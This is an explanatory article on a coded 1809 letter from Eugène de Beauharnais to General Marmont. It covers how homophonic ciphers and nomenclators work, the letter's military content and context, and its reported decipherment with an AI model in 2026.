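# The 1809 Coded Letter to Napoleon's General Marmont and Its Decipherment by AI in 2026

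## What was decoded, and what must a reader know about ciphers to follow the story?

On 30 September 2026, an engineer named Carter Church announced on X that an AI model had broken the cipher of a French military letter from March 1809. Eugène de Beauharnais, the viceroy of Italy, had sent the letter on Napoleon's orders to General Auguste de Marmont in Dalmatia, on the eastern shore of the Adriatic. Only its first line is in ordinary French. Live Science's *'A kind of Rosetta Stone'* reported two days later that Church gave the model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one prompt and one image of the letter, and had a solution about six hours later. The decoded letter is a briefing on where the French and allied armies stood just before a war with Austria.

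Church is 27 and works as an AI engineer at SentinelOne, an American cybersecurity company. He writes on his website, in *Breaking the Marmont Cipher, 1809* (Church, 2026), that he had never broken a cipher before. He told the news agency AFP that he had needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period, according to The Straits Times' *'Mixed feelings'* (2026).

He found the letter through Cryptiana, a website on historical ciphers that keeps a list of unsolved ones. Its owner is Satoshi Tomokiyo, a 58-year-old patent engineer in Japan, and Church went to him afterwards to have the solution checked. The codebreaking author Klaus Schmeh, in Cipherbrain's *Norbert Biermann solves encrypted letters from the 17th century*, recommends the site as a rich store of ciphers from before the age of cipher machines. Tomokiyo also solves ciphers himself. He was one of three amateurs who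 read a batch of coded letters by Mary, Queen of Scots, which the French national library had filed among papers about Italy. (Schneier, in *Mary Queen of Scots Letters Decrypted*, has him down as an astrophysicist.)

Eugène was Napoleon's stepson, and Marmont was a personal friend of the Emperor. Austrian territory separated Marmont's troops from every other French army. The letter addresses him as General, and he became a marshal only that summer, though news reports tend to call him Marshal Marmont.

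### Plaintext, ciphertext and key

A cipher is a procedure for turning a readable message, the plaintext, into an unreadable one, the ciphertext, and back again. The key is the table that pairs each sign in the ciphertext with what it stands for.

Suppose a clerk has a table in which A is 12, R is 40, M is 27 and E is 63. (The numbers here and in the examples below are invented, not taken from Eugène's table.) To write ARMÉE, "army", the clerk ignores the accent, looks up each letter and writes 12 40 27 63 63. A reader without the table sees only five numbers, but anyone with a copy can turn them back into the word in a few seconds.

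A cipher can use any written symbols. Esslinger (2024), in *Learning and Experiencing Cryptography with CrypTool and SageMath*, a textbook with a chapter on historical ciphers, mentions Greek letters, digits, and alchemical and zodiac signs. Eugène's letter mixes two-digit numbers with stray letters and made-up symbols. Strictly speaking, it is in cipher, though nearly everyone calls it "coded". Esslinger notes that everyday language hardly distinguishes "code" from "cipher", and that specialists still disagree about terminology.

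### Why a simple cipher is weak

The clerk's table is a substitution cipher, which replaces each letter with a sign. In the simplest version, each letter has one sign, which never changes. This version is weaker than its number of possible keys suggests. There are 26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1 ways to pair 26 letters with 26 signs, or about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, too many for anyone to try one by one.

The substitution changes how the letters look but not how often each one appears. Every language uses some letters far more than others. In English, E is the most common and Z, Q and X are the rarest, according to a Hiru News report on historical codebreaking. E is even more common in French, at very roughly one letter in six.

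The phrase *les lettres et les ordres*, "the letters and the orders", has 21 letters, and six of them are E. In the clerk's cipher, the number 63 would therefore appear six times, more often than any other sign. The next most frequent letter, S, occurs four times. Someone who has never seen the table will correctly guess that 63 means E. A single phrase might mislead, since a few French words can easily contain hardly any Es. Over a page or two, the counts settle close to the averages for the language, and the guess becomes fairly safe. Each letter found helps with the next, because the missing letters are easier to guess in a half-filled word.

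Another weakness of the example is that ARMÉE ends in 63 63. In a simple substitution, a doubled sign must stand for a doubled letter, which rules out much of the alphabet.

### What a homophonic cipher adds

A homophonic cipher deals with both problems by giving one letter several signs. For example, E might be 63, 08 or 51, and A might be 12 or 35. The clerk chooses freely among a letter's signs each time he writes it.

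| Cipher | ARMÉE in ciphertext |
|---|---|
| Simple substitution | 12 40 27 63 63 |
| Homophonic, first time the word occurs | 12 40 27 08 63 |
| Homophonic, second time the word occurs | 35 40 27 51 08 |

The doubled sign is gone, and the two homophonic versions of the word no longer match. The intended reader can decipher the word as easily as before, because each sign still stands for only one letter, and both 08 and 51 mean E.

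Giving a letter several signs also flattens the frequency counts. If a letter makes up a share *p* of the text and the clerk spreads it evenly over *k* signs, each sign gets a share of *p*/*k*. E makes up one letter in six, or nearly 17 per cent of the text. Spread over three signs, that becomes between 5 and 6 per cent each, about as often as L and O occur in French, so E no longer stands out. But if the clerk habitually writes 63 and forgets the other two signs for E, the letter becomes conspicuous again.

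Some writers used many more than three signs. Hiru News describes a letter from the Thirty Years' War in which a man named von Wandersleben used up to eight different symbols for E.

Counting single signs doesn't help with this kind of cipher, but Church probably goes too far when he writes, in his account of the Marmont letter, that counting frequencies "gets you nowhere". The plaintext is still French, with the usual French runs of letters. The search program he describes relied on this by scoring its attempts against statistics for runs of three, four and five letters.

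### What a nomenclator adds

A nomenclator combines signs for letters with signs for whole words, names or syllables. If the clerk's table also had 90 for *armée*, 91 for *de* and 92 for *Dalmatie*, the clerk could write *armée de Dalmatie* as 90 91 92, using three signs instead of the fifteen needed to spell it letter by letter.

Giving a whole word its own sign saves the clerk time and hides the words an enemy would try first, such as "Dalmatie" and "général" in a letter to a general in Dalmatia. Nothing on the page shows that 92 stands for a place name and 27 for the letter M. A codebreaker who assumes that every sign is a letter will get decent French that stops making sense in places, and won't at first know why. A name that occurs only once is harder to identify, because the only clue is the surrounding sentence.

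Many old ciphers, including Mary's and Eugène's, mixed symbols for letters with symbols for common words and names. Eugène's letter to Marmont used 155 different signs, several of them for the same letter of the alphabet and some for whole words.

### Half a key

Sometimes only part of a key survives or has been found. Suppose somebody knows that 12 is A, 27 is M and 63 is E, but has no entry for 40. In the simple cipher, 12 40 27 63 63 then gives A?MEE, and a person who knows French will easily fill in the R. This also gives them a new entry for the key, which they can try wherever else 40 occurs. If they knew fewer letters, or if the word were a name rather than a common noun, there might be several plausible ways to fill the gap, and a wrong guess would lead to errors wherever else that number occurs.

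A partial key to Eugène's cipher was online before Church began. Daniel Tant, a French historian of cryptology, compiled it, and the French cryptology association ARCSI hosts it as *Code entre Eugène de Beauharnais et le Général Grammont*, a title that gets Marmont's name wrong. The table has one sign for A and two each for C, D and several other letters. Below the alphabet is a list of words, including *de*, *général* and *vous*, with nothing beside them.

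### Transcribing, reading with the key, and deciphering without it

Headlines about the letter say that AI "decoded" or "cracked" it. Those verbs run together three jobs that call for quite different skills.

Transcription means turning the marks on a page into a list of distinct signs that can be counted and compared. Printed numbers can simply be copied, but handwriting requires many small decisions. If a page contains both a plain 7 and a 7 with a bar through it, these may be two signs with different meanings, or the clerk may have added the bar only sometimes. Wrongly splitting them creates a sign that never existed and undercounts the real one, while wrongly merging them mixes up two letters for the rest of the work. Esslinger lists other hazards: slips by the original scribe, mistakes by the transcriber, damaged pages and difficult handwriting. Church writes that no transcription of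 the letter to Marmont existed.

Deciphering with a known key is clerical work that requires patience and a correct copy of the cipher table, but no ingenuity. If the letter reached Marmont, someone on his staff presumably looked up its signs in the table one by one.

Decipherment here means recovering the plaintext without the full key, which specialists also call cryptanalysis. The codebreaker has the ciphertext, a good idea of the language and possibly part of the key, and must work out the table and the message together, using each to find more of the other. Codebreakers now leave much of the searching to a solver, a computer program that tries many possible keys and scores each resulting text by how closely it resembles French.

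Antal, Pavuk and colleagues (2026), who tested ChatGPT on encrypted historical postcards, treated transcribing and interpreting the image as one part of the task and deciphering the transcribed text as another. The distinction matters because a system could transcribe a letter perfectly and still fail to decipher it, or be good at solving ciphers but unable to read a blurred photograph.

Church claims both the transcription and the decipherment, which he describes as usually separate skills and often separate careers. Linternaute's *Une lettre militaire envoyée sur ordre de Napoléon déchiffrée après 217 ans* (2026) quotes a post on X in which he wrote that the cipher was not difficult and that cryptographers could easily have broken it, given the time and energy. In his view, the job was laborious because it meant transcribing, cataloguing, translating and deciphering the text, which takes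 several kinds of expertise. His claim is more modest than those in most of the headlines, and probably more accurate.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a general-purpose AI model, a program trained on very large amounts of data to handle almost any kind of request, including codebreaking. It can read images and write and run computer programs, so the same model could transcribe the page and build a program to decipher it.

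### The main dates

- **March 1809.** On the 16th Napoleon writes from Paris, telling Eugène to send Marmont a letter in cipher. Eugène's letter follows later in the month.
- **1969.** Lieutenant-Colonel J. Vilcoq publishes a picture of the letter, with the wrong date, in a French army history journal. Cavarroc, in *les articles consacrés au chiffre dans la revue historique des armées*, places the article on pages 22 to 27 of that year's fourth issue. The picture is the only known source for the ciphertext.
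- **18 September 2026.** Church's write-up bears this date, twelve days before the announcement that brought it to wider notice.
- **30 September 2026.** Church announces the result on X.
- **2 October 2026.** Live Science publishes its report, and so does Euronews, under the headline Euronews' *AI decodes 217-year-old Napoleonic letter in 6 hours* (2026). The French site Linternaute follows on 6 October.
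- **16 October 2026.** AFP sends out a longer report on AI and old ciphers, with Church and Tomokiyo both interviewed. The Straits Times carries it, as does Digital Journal's *'Mixed feelings'* (2026).

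## What does the letter say, and why was it sent in code?

Eugène wrote the letter in the last weeks of an uneasy peace between France and Austria. Napoleon had beaten Austria in 1805, and the Austrians had stayed out of his wars since. In the spring of 1808, he deposed the Spanish Bourbons and gave their kingdom to his brother Joseph. According to Church, the Austrian government concluded that its own ruling family, the Habsburgs, would be next unless Austria attacked while Napoleon's best troops were busy in Spain. Those who wanted war pointed to Bailén, in southern Spain, where an entire French corps had surrendered in July 1808. Austria decided on war on 8 February 1809.

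Archduke Charles, the Austrian Emperor's younger brother and best general, had spent three years rebuilding the army. Church puts it at 340,000 regular soldiers, plus a new militia, the Landwehr, which nominally had 240,000 men.

Napoleon had returned from Spain to Paris in January without many of his experienced regiments. The forces he could use against Austria were scattered from Poland to the Adriatic, and many belonged to his allies. In Italy he relied on Eugène, who was 27 and governed the north of the country for him but had never commanded an army in battle.

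Marmont was worse placed than any of the others. He had about 13,000 men by Napoleon's count, supposedly the finest troops in that part of Europe, stationed in Dalmatia, the coastal strip of what is now Croatia. Austrian territory blocked the way out by land, and the alternative was to cross the Adriatic, where British warships were hunting for French ones. Once war began, Marmont would have to either defend Dalmatia or fight his way north to join another commander.

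### Napoleon's instruction of 16 March

Napoleon instructed Eugène to tell Marmont where every French and allied army was. He wanted the information sent in a letter in cipher, carried by an intelligent officer ("dans une lettre chiffrée et par un officier intelligent").

The French phrase means only that the officer should be quick-witted. *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), in The News International, translates it as "an intelligence officer", which would suggest a spy or a member of a secret service. Euronews's "a reliable officer" is closer. Napoleon had good reason to be particular, because the courier might have to talk his way past an Austrian post or decide quickly whether to destroy the letter, and Marmont would presumably have questions for him.

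Church calls the surviving letter "that letter, or one written to exactly that order". Its opening line mentions Eugène's letters of the 8th, 14th and 20th of the month, so he can't have written it before the 20th. Church dates it to late March, partly by comparing it with other letters of the time. The gap after the 16th is unsurprising, since Napoleon's order first had to travel from Paris to Italy.

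Much of the press coverage names the wrong sender. The summary of Blick's *L'IA résout une énigme napoléonienne indéchiffrable depuis 200 ans* (2026) calls it a coded letter "de Napoléon", although the AFP report below it says he only ordered it. In Russia, Родина's *Секретное письмо Наполеона из 1809-го взломала нейросеть* (2026) also says Napoleon sent it, and Себелева's *«Не бойтесь этого сброда»* ("Don't be afraid of this rabble") says he dictated it to his stepson.

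The decoded text shows that Napoleon didn't write the letter. The first sentence begins in plain French and continues in cipher, and the part in cipher describes the earlier letters. According to the French text that Linternaute prints, they contained the orders and instructions "que sa Majesté m'a chargé de vous donner" ("that His Majesty charged me to give you"), so the writer was passing on Napoleon's orders. The partial key on the ARCSI site, which is older than Church's work, also has Eugène's name in its heading.

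### What Marmont was told

Eugène had sent the orders in earlier letters, and this one is mostly information. After mentioning those letters, he writes that he hastens "today" to tell Marmont the position of the French and allied armies.

He goes through the armies one by one, usually giving the commander's title rather than his surname. Marmont would have known these titles, but they make the letter harder to follow now. Marshal Davout, for example, appears as the Duke of Auerstedt, after the battle he won there in 1806. The table follows the Russian translation by Себелева, with the commanders' usual names added.

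| Name in the letter | Usual name | His force and where it stood |
|---|---|---|
| Duke of Danzig | Marshal Lefebvre | 40,000 Bavarians, holding Munich and Passau |
| Prince Poniatowski | Józef Poniatowski | 30,000 Poles, camped on the Vistula and threatening Kraków |
| Prince of Ponte Corvo | Marshal Bernadotte | the Saxon army, in front of Dresden |
| Duke of Auerstedt | Marshal Davout | 80,000 French, holding Bayreuth |
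| Duke of Rivoli | Marshal Masséna | 60,000 men, quartered at Ulm and Donauwörth |
| General Oudinot | Nicolas Oudinot | an elite corps of 40,000 |

Eugène also reports Austrian troops at Laybach (now Ljubljana), Klagenfurt, Villach and Salzburg, according to La Presse de Tunisie's *1809, l'ordre de Napoléon ; 2026, la solution* (2026). The first three towns are on the Italian side, and Salzburg is on the Bavarian side. Laybach would have interested Marmont most, because it lay on his way north.

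Eugène then argues from the list that Austria "court à sa perte", or is hurrying to her ruin. In the English version that Euronews quotes, he writes that the Russians are marching against Austria and that the army of Friuli, his own force in the corner of Italy next to Austria, has 80,000 men. Counting the corps in Dalmatia as well, but not the reserves now forming in the rear, he says it is plain that Austria will be attacked on every side at once.

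The geography supports him. The Poles were north of Austria, the Saxons and Davout to the north-west, the Bavarians to the west, and Eugène to the south-west. Marmont was at the southern end of this ring. The numbers look encouraging too. The five forces in the table and Eugène's 80,000 men add up to 330,000, about as many as the whole regular Austrian army by Church's figure, not counting the Saxons, the Russians or Marmont's own troops.

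Eugène gives Marmont very few instructions. He tells him that when the order to march comes, he must not be overawed by "quelques troupes ou un rassemblement de canailles" (a few troops or a gathering of rabble). Eugène was probably thinking of the militia and armed peasants whom the Austrians could raise along the border.

### Why Marmont needed it, and what the Austrians would have learned

Unlike Davout, Marmont had no neighbouring commanders to whom he could send a rider for news. His options depended on events hundreds of miles away, above all on how many troops Austria could spare to fight him. If the main Austrian army was busy in Germany and Eugène's army was tying down another large part of Austria's forces in Italy, the troops between Marmont and Laybach would be few and second-rate, and he could march safely. If the French in Germany were weak, he might lose his corps on the same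 march. The letter's list of armies therefore supported its closing advice not to be frightened by whatever he met on the road.

Linternaute takes the letter to be partly an attempt to reassure an isolated commander. That seems right, and it is a reason for caution about the troop figures. They are all round numbers, and some are hard to reconcile with what happened a few weeks later. The letter gives Poniatowski 30,000 men, but he met the Austrians at Raszyn in April with roughly 14,000. It gives Eugène 80,000, but he fought his own first battle that month with fewer than 40,000. These comparisons are slightly unfair, because an army on paper is always larger than the part of it that reaches a battlefield, but in both cases the letter's figure is the higher one.

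The sentence about the Russians is even less accurate. The Tsar was Napoleon's ally and had promised to help if Austria attacked, but his troops did not enter Austrian territory until June, and then they hardly fought. In March they were not marching against Austria in any way that could have helped Marmont. Eugène may not have known this, and may have been repeating what he had heard from Paris.

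If the Austrians had captured and read the letter, they would have had the French deployment on a single sheet, a point Себелева makes in general terms. They would have learned which troops each commander had, how many men he was supposed to have, and which town he held. They would also have seen that Davout at Bayreuth was a long way from Masséna at Ulm, with the Bavarians to the south-east. An army about to invade Bavaria could have used this to try to beat the separate corps before they united.

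The letter's list of Laybach, Klagenfurt, Villach and Salzburg would also have shown the Austrian staff which of their troop concentrations the French had noticed and which they might have missed. The Austrians would also have learned that Marmont was waiting for an order to move, which would have helped the commander across the border from him most.

Some of this can't have been secret, because 80,000 men around a German town can't be hidden, and Austria presumably had people in Bavaria who could estimate their numbers. Numbers and positions also go out of date within weeks. An Austrian general who believed the figures might even have become more cautious than he needed to be. Still, Napoleon plainly thought the risk worth guarding against, and anyone who stopped the officer would have learned only the general's name and the dates of three other letters, which the opening line gave away.

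### The war that followed

Austria attacked first, on three fronts, rather than being attacked on every side. On 10 April, about two weeks after Eugène wrote, Archduke Charles led the main army into Bavaria. Other Austrian armies invaded Italy and the Duchy of Warsaw, the Polish state that Napoleon had set up. Poniatowski had to give up Warsaw after the Battle of Raszyn. Eugène lost his first battle, at Sacile in Friuli, on 16 April and retreated westwards, away from Marmont. These setbacks made the encirclement described in the letter look much weaker for a few weeks.

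The campaign turned in Bavaria, where Napoleon arrived and beat Charles in several days of fighting. He entered Vienna on 13 May. The Austrians in Italy had to fall back to defend their own country, and Eugène followed them.

Marmont's war began badly too. In late April an Austrian force from Croatia, including many border infantry and militia, pushed him back. They were more or less the troops Eugène had told him not to worry about. In mid-May, with the war elsewhere going against Austria, Marmont counterattacked, captured the Austrian commander and fought his way north. He reached Fiume (now Rijeka) at the end of May and Laybach in early June.

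Marmont's corps joined Napoleon's army near Vienna just in time for the battle of Wagram on 5 and 6 July, the largest and bloodiest of the war. It spent most of the battle in reserve. Marmont then led part of the pursuit and caught up with Charles's much larger army at Znaim, in Moravia, on 10 July. He attacked, got into difficulties and held on until Masséna's troops arrived. An armistice stopped the fighting there and effectively ended the war.

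Napoleon made Marmont a marshal on 12 July 1809. La Presse de Tunisie gives the month correctly, but Live Science and Linternaute both give him the rank too early, although Linternaute also quotes Eugène addressing him as "Monsieur le Général Marmont". Cryptiana got both the rank and the year wrong when it listed the cipher as an "Encoded Letter to Marshal Marmont (1807)".

It is unclear whether the letter influenced Marmont's march. Себелева writes that after receiving this information he joined Napoleon's main forces, distinguished himself at Wagram and was made a marshal. But the article offers no evidence that he received the letter, and Wagram was not one of his better performances. The press reports mention no reply from Marmont, receipt or remark in his papers that would show it arrived.

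The picture of the letter gives little evidence of whether it was deciphered at the time. Clerks sometimes wrote the plaintext between the lines when they deciphered a letter, and the picture shows none among the 24 rows of cipher. But a clerk could just as well have used a separate sheet, and the pictured letter may be a file copy rather than the one the general received.

Proof that Marmont received the letter would not show that it influenced him. He moved north in May, when the Austrians had lost in Bavaria and were leaving Italy. By then a list of everyone's positions in March was of little use to him, and those events are enough to explain his decision. At most, the letter could have given him some confidence during the bad weeks of April, but there is no evidence yet that it did.

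### What it adds to the history of 1809

Most of the military information was already in print. Napoleon's letter of 16 March has been available since 1865 in the published edition of his correspondence. Linternaute reports that the correspondence between Napoleon and Eugène lists the same armies in the same order, with similar figures. This helps greatly in checking Church's solution, but it also means that historians learn little from it about where the armies were. Historians studying Davout's corps in March 1809 would in any case consult its returns, the regular reports of how many men each unit had, before a morale-raising summary sent to Dalmatia. They would look for Austrian positions in the Austrian archives and use Eugène's list as evidence of where the French believed the Austrians to be.

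The printed order already showed what Napoleon wanted Marmont to hear, and the deciphered letter now shows what Eugène wrote in response. Eugène evidently did as he was told, even listing the armies in the same sequence. He also used the facts to argue that Austria was doomed and that Marmont should therefore be bold. For a biographer of either man, the letter is a modest gain because it shows a young viceroy, in the last weeks before his first battle, steadying an older and more experienced general in language that was partly the Emperor's.

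The phrase that has attracted the most attention is incomplete in the printed version of Napoleon's order, where the sentence about Marmont not letting himself be stopped breaks off at "par une poignée de…" ("by a handful of…"). Родина, which mistakes the published correspondence for Napoleon's memoirs, reports that the decoded letter supplies the ending, "a gathering of rabble".

La Presse de Tunisie is more cautious and treats Eugène's words as a paraphrase, which doesn't prove what the Emperor wrote. This is the better reading, because Eugène was not copying word for word. He has a "gathering" where Napoleon has a "handful", and he also mentions "a few troops". If he was willing to change that much, he could also have replaced the noun, perhaps with a politer one. Putting the two halves together gives "une poignée de canailles", a handful of rabble, and Napoleon may well have written exactly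 that. His original letter would show which noun he used, if it survives and is legible at that point.

According to Eugène, the letters of 8, 14 and 20 March contained the orders, so finding them would reveal more about what Marmont was supposed to do than this letter does.

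## What kind of cipher protected the letter, and why had nobody read it?

Eugène's office used a small cipher whose whole table would fit on a sheet or two of paper. Napoleon's commanders also had much larger ones. Lehning (2020), in *Le déclin de l'art de chiffrer sous Napoléon*, describes both kinds and criticizes how the army used them. France had excelled at ciphers under the Rossignols, a family of royal codebreakers in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. The Revolution then closed the *cabinet noir*, the office that secretly opened the mail, which had been a major grievance in 1789. Lehning believes that a skill passed down through generations disappeared with it.

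### Small tables and large codes

The simplest small ciphers had one sign for each letter. The Prince of Condé, who led an army of émigrés against the Revolution, used one with his son and grandson in the 1790s, according to Cryptiana (2026). Other small ciphers added signs for syllables and words. ARCSI's *Petit chiffre de 1813* has numbers up to about 280, which stand for single letters, syllables such as *di* and *ki*, and a few useful words such as *retraite*. It also covers many Polish place names, so it was evidently made for one theatre of war.

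Some small ciphers served just two people. Cryptiana's *Transcoding of Message in Code by Napoleon's General (1812)* (2021) mentions one between Marmont and a man named Jardet. If the enemy gets hold of the table for such a cipher, only two people need a new one. The two also exchange few letters in it, which gives a codebreaker little to work with. But nobody else can read those letters, so a general with ten correspondents needs ten tables.

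The commanders of the several French armies in Spain, who had to coordinate across hostile country, shared a large code that the British called the "Great Paris Cipher". War minister Henri Clarke used it on 19 October 1812 in a dispatch from Paris to General Caffarelli, who commanded the Army of the North in Spain. *A dispatch from the French Minister of War Clarke to General Caffarelli* (Hansky, 2021) traces the code to a seventeenth-century diplomatic code with about 1,200 entries. For use in Spain, the French expanded it to about 1,400 by adding entries for places, rivers, armies and commanders.

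Clarke's clerk left most of the dispatch in ordinary French and put three short passages into numbers. This is the first passage:

| Numbers | French | English |
|---|---|---|
| 280 | demandé | asked for |
| 597 | quelques | a few |
| 914 | jours | days |
| 544 | de | of |
| 1096, 637, 173 | re-po-s | rest |
| 330 | après | after |
| 413, 656 | les-quels | which |

The French phrase for "asked for a few days' rest, after which" has forty letters and is written with ten numbers. Common words have their own numbers, but the clerk had to build *repos*, "rest", from three pieces. Later in the dispatch, the River Tagus is written as 1383, while the town of Tarancón takes four numbers (*ta-ra-n-con*). The clerk also wrote *direct-ant* where he needed *dirigeant*, "heading", possibly because he couldn't find the right syllables.

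The cipher uses so many numbers that most appear rarely in any one message. A codebreaker therefore needs a great many messages before counting how often each number appears helps much.

| Cipher | Date | Approximate size | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eugène and Marmont | 1809 | at least 155 signs | letters and common words |
| Great Paris Cipher | 1812 | 1,400 numbers | letters, syllables, words, places, armies |
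| Petit chiffre | 1813 | 280 numbers | letters, syllables, words, places |

### How the British read captured dispatches

George Scovell, an officer on Wellington's staff, broke both small and large French codes in Spain and Portugal. He had plenty of material, because Spanish guerrillas ambushed French couriers so often that the French sent important messages several times by different routes. According to Lehning, Scovell also ran a corps of scouts, chosen partly because they spoke French, Spanish and English, who carried British messages and intercepted French ones.

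The French first used a code of 150 numbers, which Scovell broke in two days, according to navyhistory.au. This may well have been Marmont's code. He took command of the French Army of Portugal in 1811 and, according to Church, who cites Tomokiyo, was then using a code of only about 150 entries.

Scovell then spent months on the Great Paris Cipher, which followed. His papers contain 41 captured dispatches and the table he pieced together from them. The French helped him by using the same table until after the Battle of Vitoria in June 1813, when Wellington's troops captured King Joseph's own copy. Some French codes were used for less time. SPYSCAPE's *Napoleon's Spy Games*, a popular account, mentions one for Napoleon and Marshal Davout that lasted from late August to early December 1813.

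French clerks also helped him by enciphering only the parts of a message they thought secret. Hansky points out that in Clarke's dispatch, the surrounding French makes it obvious that the second enciphered passage gives a time and the third a place. Someone at the receiving end glued on a strip of paper with the plaintext. The margin also has the same passages in a second code, perhaps for forwarding to divisional commanders. Anyone who captured that sheet would have had the message in French and in two codes.

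Lehning describes a similar blunder from Germany in September 1813. Marshal Berthier, Napoleon's chief of staff, sent two copies of one dispatch. One was almost entirely in cipher, and the other mixed cipher with plain French. An enemy with both copies could guess the enciphered words in the second from the French around them, then use those guesses to decipher the first. In Lehning's view, the French turned all their ciphers into small ones by the way they used them.

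### The cipher of 1809

Eugène's clerk was more careful than Clarke's or Berthier's. He left the opening line in plain French, and Church found one other readable word, CONSEQUENT, in the fourteenth row, probably part of *par conséquent* ("consequently"). The rest of the 24 rows is cipher, about 1,300 signs.

Those 1,300 signs include 155 different ones. Two digits can make at most a hundred different numbers, which probably explains why the table also needed letters and invented symbols. The full table may have been larger, since a single message need not use every sign.

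According to Church, 29 of the signs stand for whole words and two for a double S, which leaves 124. If nearly all of these stand for single letters, each letter of the alphabet has about five signs on average, and the common ones presumably have more. Anyone counting signs in Eugène's letter would therefore find each one between eight and nine times on average, instead of about fifty times if the same text used one sign per letter.

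The vocabulary is the weaker part of the design. Clarke's clerk had numbers for rivers and armies, but the words in the surviving partial key are nearly all common ones, such as *à*, *dans*, *il*, *leur* and *pour*. *Général*, *Maréchal* and *sa Majesté* are among the most military terms. If that list is nearly complete, the clerk had to spell out Danzig, Passau and Dalmatia letter by letter, and long names like these help a codebreaker who knows which war the letter concerns.

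Vienna had long had one of Europe's best codebreaking offices, and Scovell had broken a different code of about the same size in two days, which suggests that a good codebreaker could have broken this one. But Scovell could hope for more captured messages in his code, and an Austrian with only this letter would have had less to work with. He would also have had to read it before the troop positions went out of date, so a cipher that took a month to break would have been secure enough.

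### Tant's sheet and the name "Grammont"

Church started from the picture of the letter and Daniel Tant's partial table on the ARCSI site. That table is almost certainly the ARCSI sheet headed "Eugène de Beauharnais et le Général Grammont", with the date 1809. The sheet matches Church's description of a table by Tant, on that site, for this cipher, with every space for a word-sign left blank.

"Grammont" is then a slip for Marmont. The two names look and sound alike, and Marmont's name appears in the letter's opening line. A stronger reason is that Church used the table's values for 435 of the letter's signs, about a third of the total, and the rest of his solution is consistent with them. A table that Eugène had drawn up for someone else would have produced nonsense, unless he gave two generals the same one.

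The word list adds some support. It has 29 entries, if *sa Majesté* counts as one, and Church found 29 word-signs in the letter. Tant also lists two signs for a double S, as does Church. The matching count of 29 could be chance, since one word can have several signs and some words in the table may not occur in the letter.

Church says that Tant's table has 33 letter values, but the sheet has 40 filled entries (24 numbers and 16 other signs), or 38 without the two for double S. Church may have counted only the signs that occur in the letter, or dropped some that he thought unreliable. One pair does look unreliable, because the sheet appears to use the same sign, a small *l*, for both P and double S. Whoever typed the table may have merged two similar hand-drawn marks. These discrepancies cast little doubt on which table Church used. The 33 values can't stand for 33 different letters, because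 the sheet covers 24 letters of the alphabet, many of them with two signs.

It is less clear where Tant got his values. His sheet looks more like a copy of a damaged or incomplete table, or of one whose invented symbols were too awkward to type, than the work of a codebreaker. A codebreaker would normally find the signs for E first and find several of them, but Tant has only one for E, and he has one for K, which French hardly uses. A codebreaker would also have no reason to list words without knowing their signs.

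If so, Church's statement that the key didn't survive may be too strong. Part of it apparently did, and the original may still be in an archive, as the table for the Clarke dispatch was. Cipherbrain's *A coded dispatch from 1812 and its exciting story* reports that the historian Jean-François Bouchaudy found that table in the French military archive at Vincennes. Other tables may turn up through the ARCSI site, where the compiler of an inventory of old codes asks readers to tell him of any they find.

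The News International reports that nobody had connected Tant's key with this letter before. Mismatched labels may be part of the reason. Cryptiana listed the letter as one to Marmont from 1807, while Tant's sheet was for a General Grammont in 1809, so a search by name or year would have missed the connection.

### Where the letter has been

The earliest known publication of the letter is from 1969, when Lieutenant-Colonel Vilcoq printed a picture of it in his article on ciphers under the First Empire. The original's location isn't given in Church's account or the press reports. Vilcoq, an army officer writing for the army's history journal, may well have found it in the military archives at Vincennes, which would be a sensible place to look. A better photograph would help in reading doubtful signs, and the back of the sheet or the papers filed with it might show whether the letter ever reached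 Dalmatia.

Persée, a French academic archive, later put the journal online. Its scan of the plate, which follows page 24, measures 1,202 by 1,836 pixels, leaving about nineteen pixels for each sign. That is enough to make out a printed digit but not much for a small handwritten symbol.

Cryptiana's entry quoted the opening line and described the type of cipher but did not reproduce the 24 rows, so anyone who wanted to try solving it first had to track down the journal. Since Church's work, Tomokiyo has marked the entry as solved and changed the year from 1807 to 1809, according to DeepTech's *尘封217年的拿破仑密信，被GPT-6 Astra用6小时解开* (2026).

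### "Unread for 217 years"

Eugène's clerk had the French text in front of him when he enciphered the letter, so it can't literally have been "unread for 217 years", as Church's subtitle says, or readable now "for the first time", as Live Science writes. If the courier got through, Marmont's staff had the table and presumably read the letter within a day. Even if he didn't, Eugène's office could have read its own copy for as long as it kept the key.

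The letter is 217 years old, but it is not known how long it was unreadable, because nobody recorded when the last person able to read it died or lost the decoding table.

Unless someone came across the original, nobody outside the archive could attempt the cipher before the plate appeared in 1969, so codebreakers had at most 57 years to work on it. For much of that time, they could see it only by finding an old issue of a specialist French journal that contained a short article on ciphers.

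Church describes one earlier attempt, by Daniel Bourdeau, who had read or partly read more than thirty ciphers from lists like Tomokiyo's in a few weeks, apparently with AI models. He gave up on this one because he could not find the ciphertext published anywhere, noting that there was "nothing to work on". Church calls this the "standing verdict" on the cipher, though Bourdeau had no copy from which to judge its difficulty.

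DeepTech, however, says that many people had studied the cipher without publishing a full solution, but it doesn't name any of them. Some may have tried and kept quiet, since amateurs seldom publish their failures, and Tant or whoever supplied his table clearly knew something about the system. But the ciphertext's absence from the main list of unsolved ciphers makes it hard to believe that many had worked on it seriously. The Straits Times seems more accurate in saying that the letter had "lain ignored" in an online archive.

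Church told AFP that historians "have more important problems to solve", so ciphers like this often "sit unattended". Historians had particularly little reason to decipher this letter, since most of its military information was already in print. The AFP report suggests that deciphering it by hand might have taken weeks, and the work would have told them little that was new.

Mary, Queen of Scots' coded letters went unread for a related reason. National Geographic's *Decoded secret letters reveal royal plot against Queen Elizabeth I* quotes George Lasry, one of the three people who solved them, as saying that scholars had "no incentive" to do so because nobody knew she had written them. The 1809 letter had Marmont's name on its first line, but that didn't give anyone enough incentive to solve it.

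Nobody has reported that a skilled codebreaker tried and failed to read the letter to Marmont, as happened with some other old ciphers. In 1690 the French minister Louvois sent five coded letters to an officer named Lauzun. A codebreaker of the time tried to read them and failed, and they remained unsolved until Norbert Biermann succeeded more than three centuries later, according to Cipherbrain.

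A place on Tomokiyo's list doesn't prove that a cipher is hard to break either. He uses the list partly to ask for help, and some entries remain unsolved only because another document hasn't turned up. Tomokiyo thought one entry, a paragraph in a 1574 letter from Charles de Danzay, the French ambassador to Denmark, might be too short to solve by analysis. Sergey Ryabov solved it by finding a 1578 letter with the decipherment written in the margin. Eugène's letter was long enough to work on, and both the picture and a third of the solution were already online. It had lacked someone willing to put the two together and finish the solution, and Church gave that work to GPT-6 Astra.

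## What did the AI do in the six hours, and what did people do?

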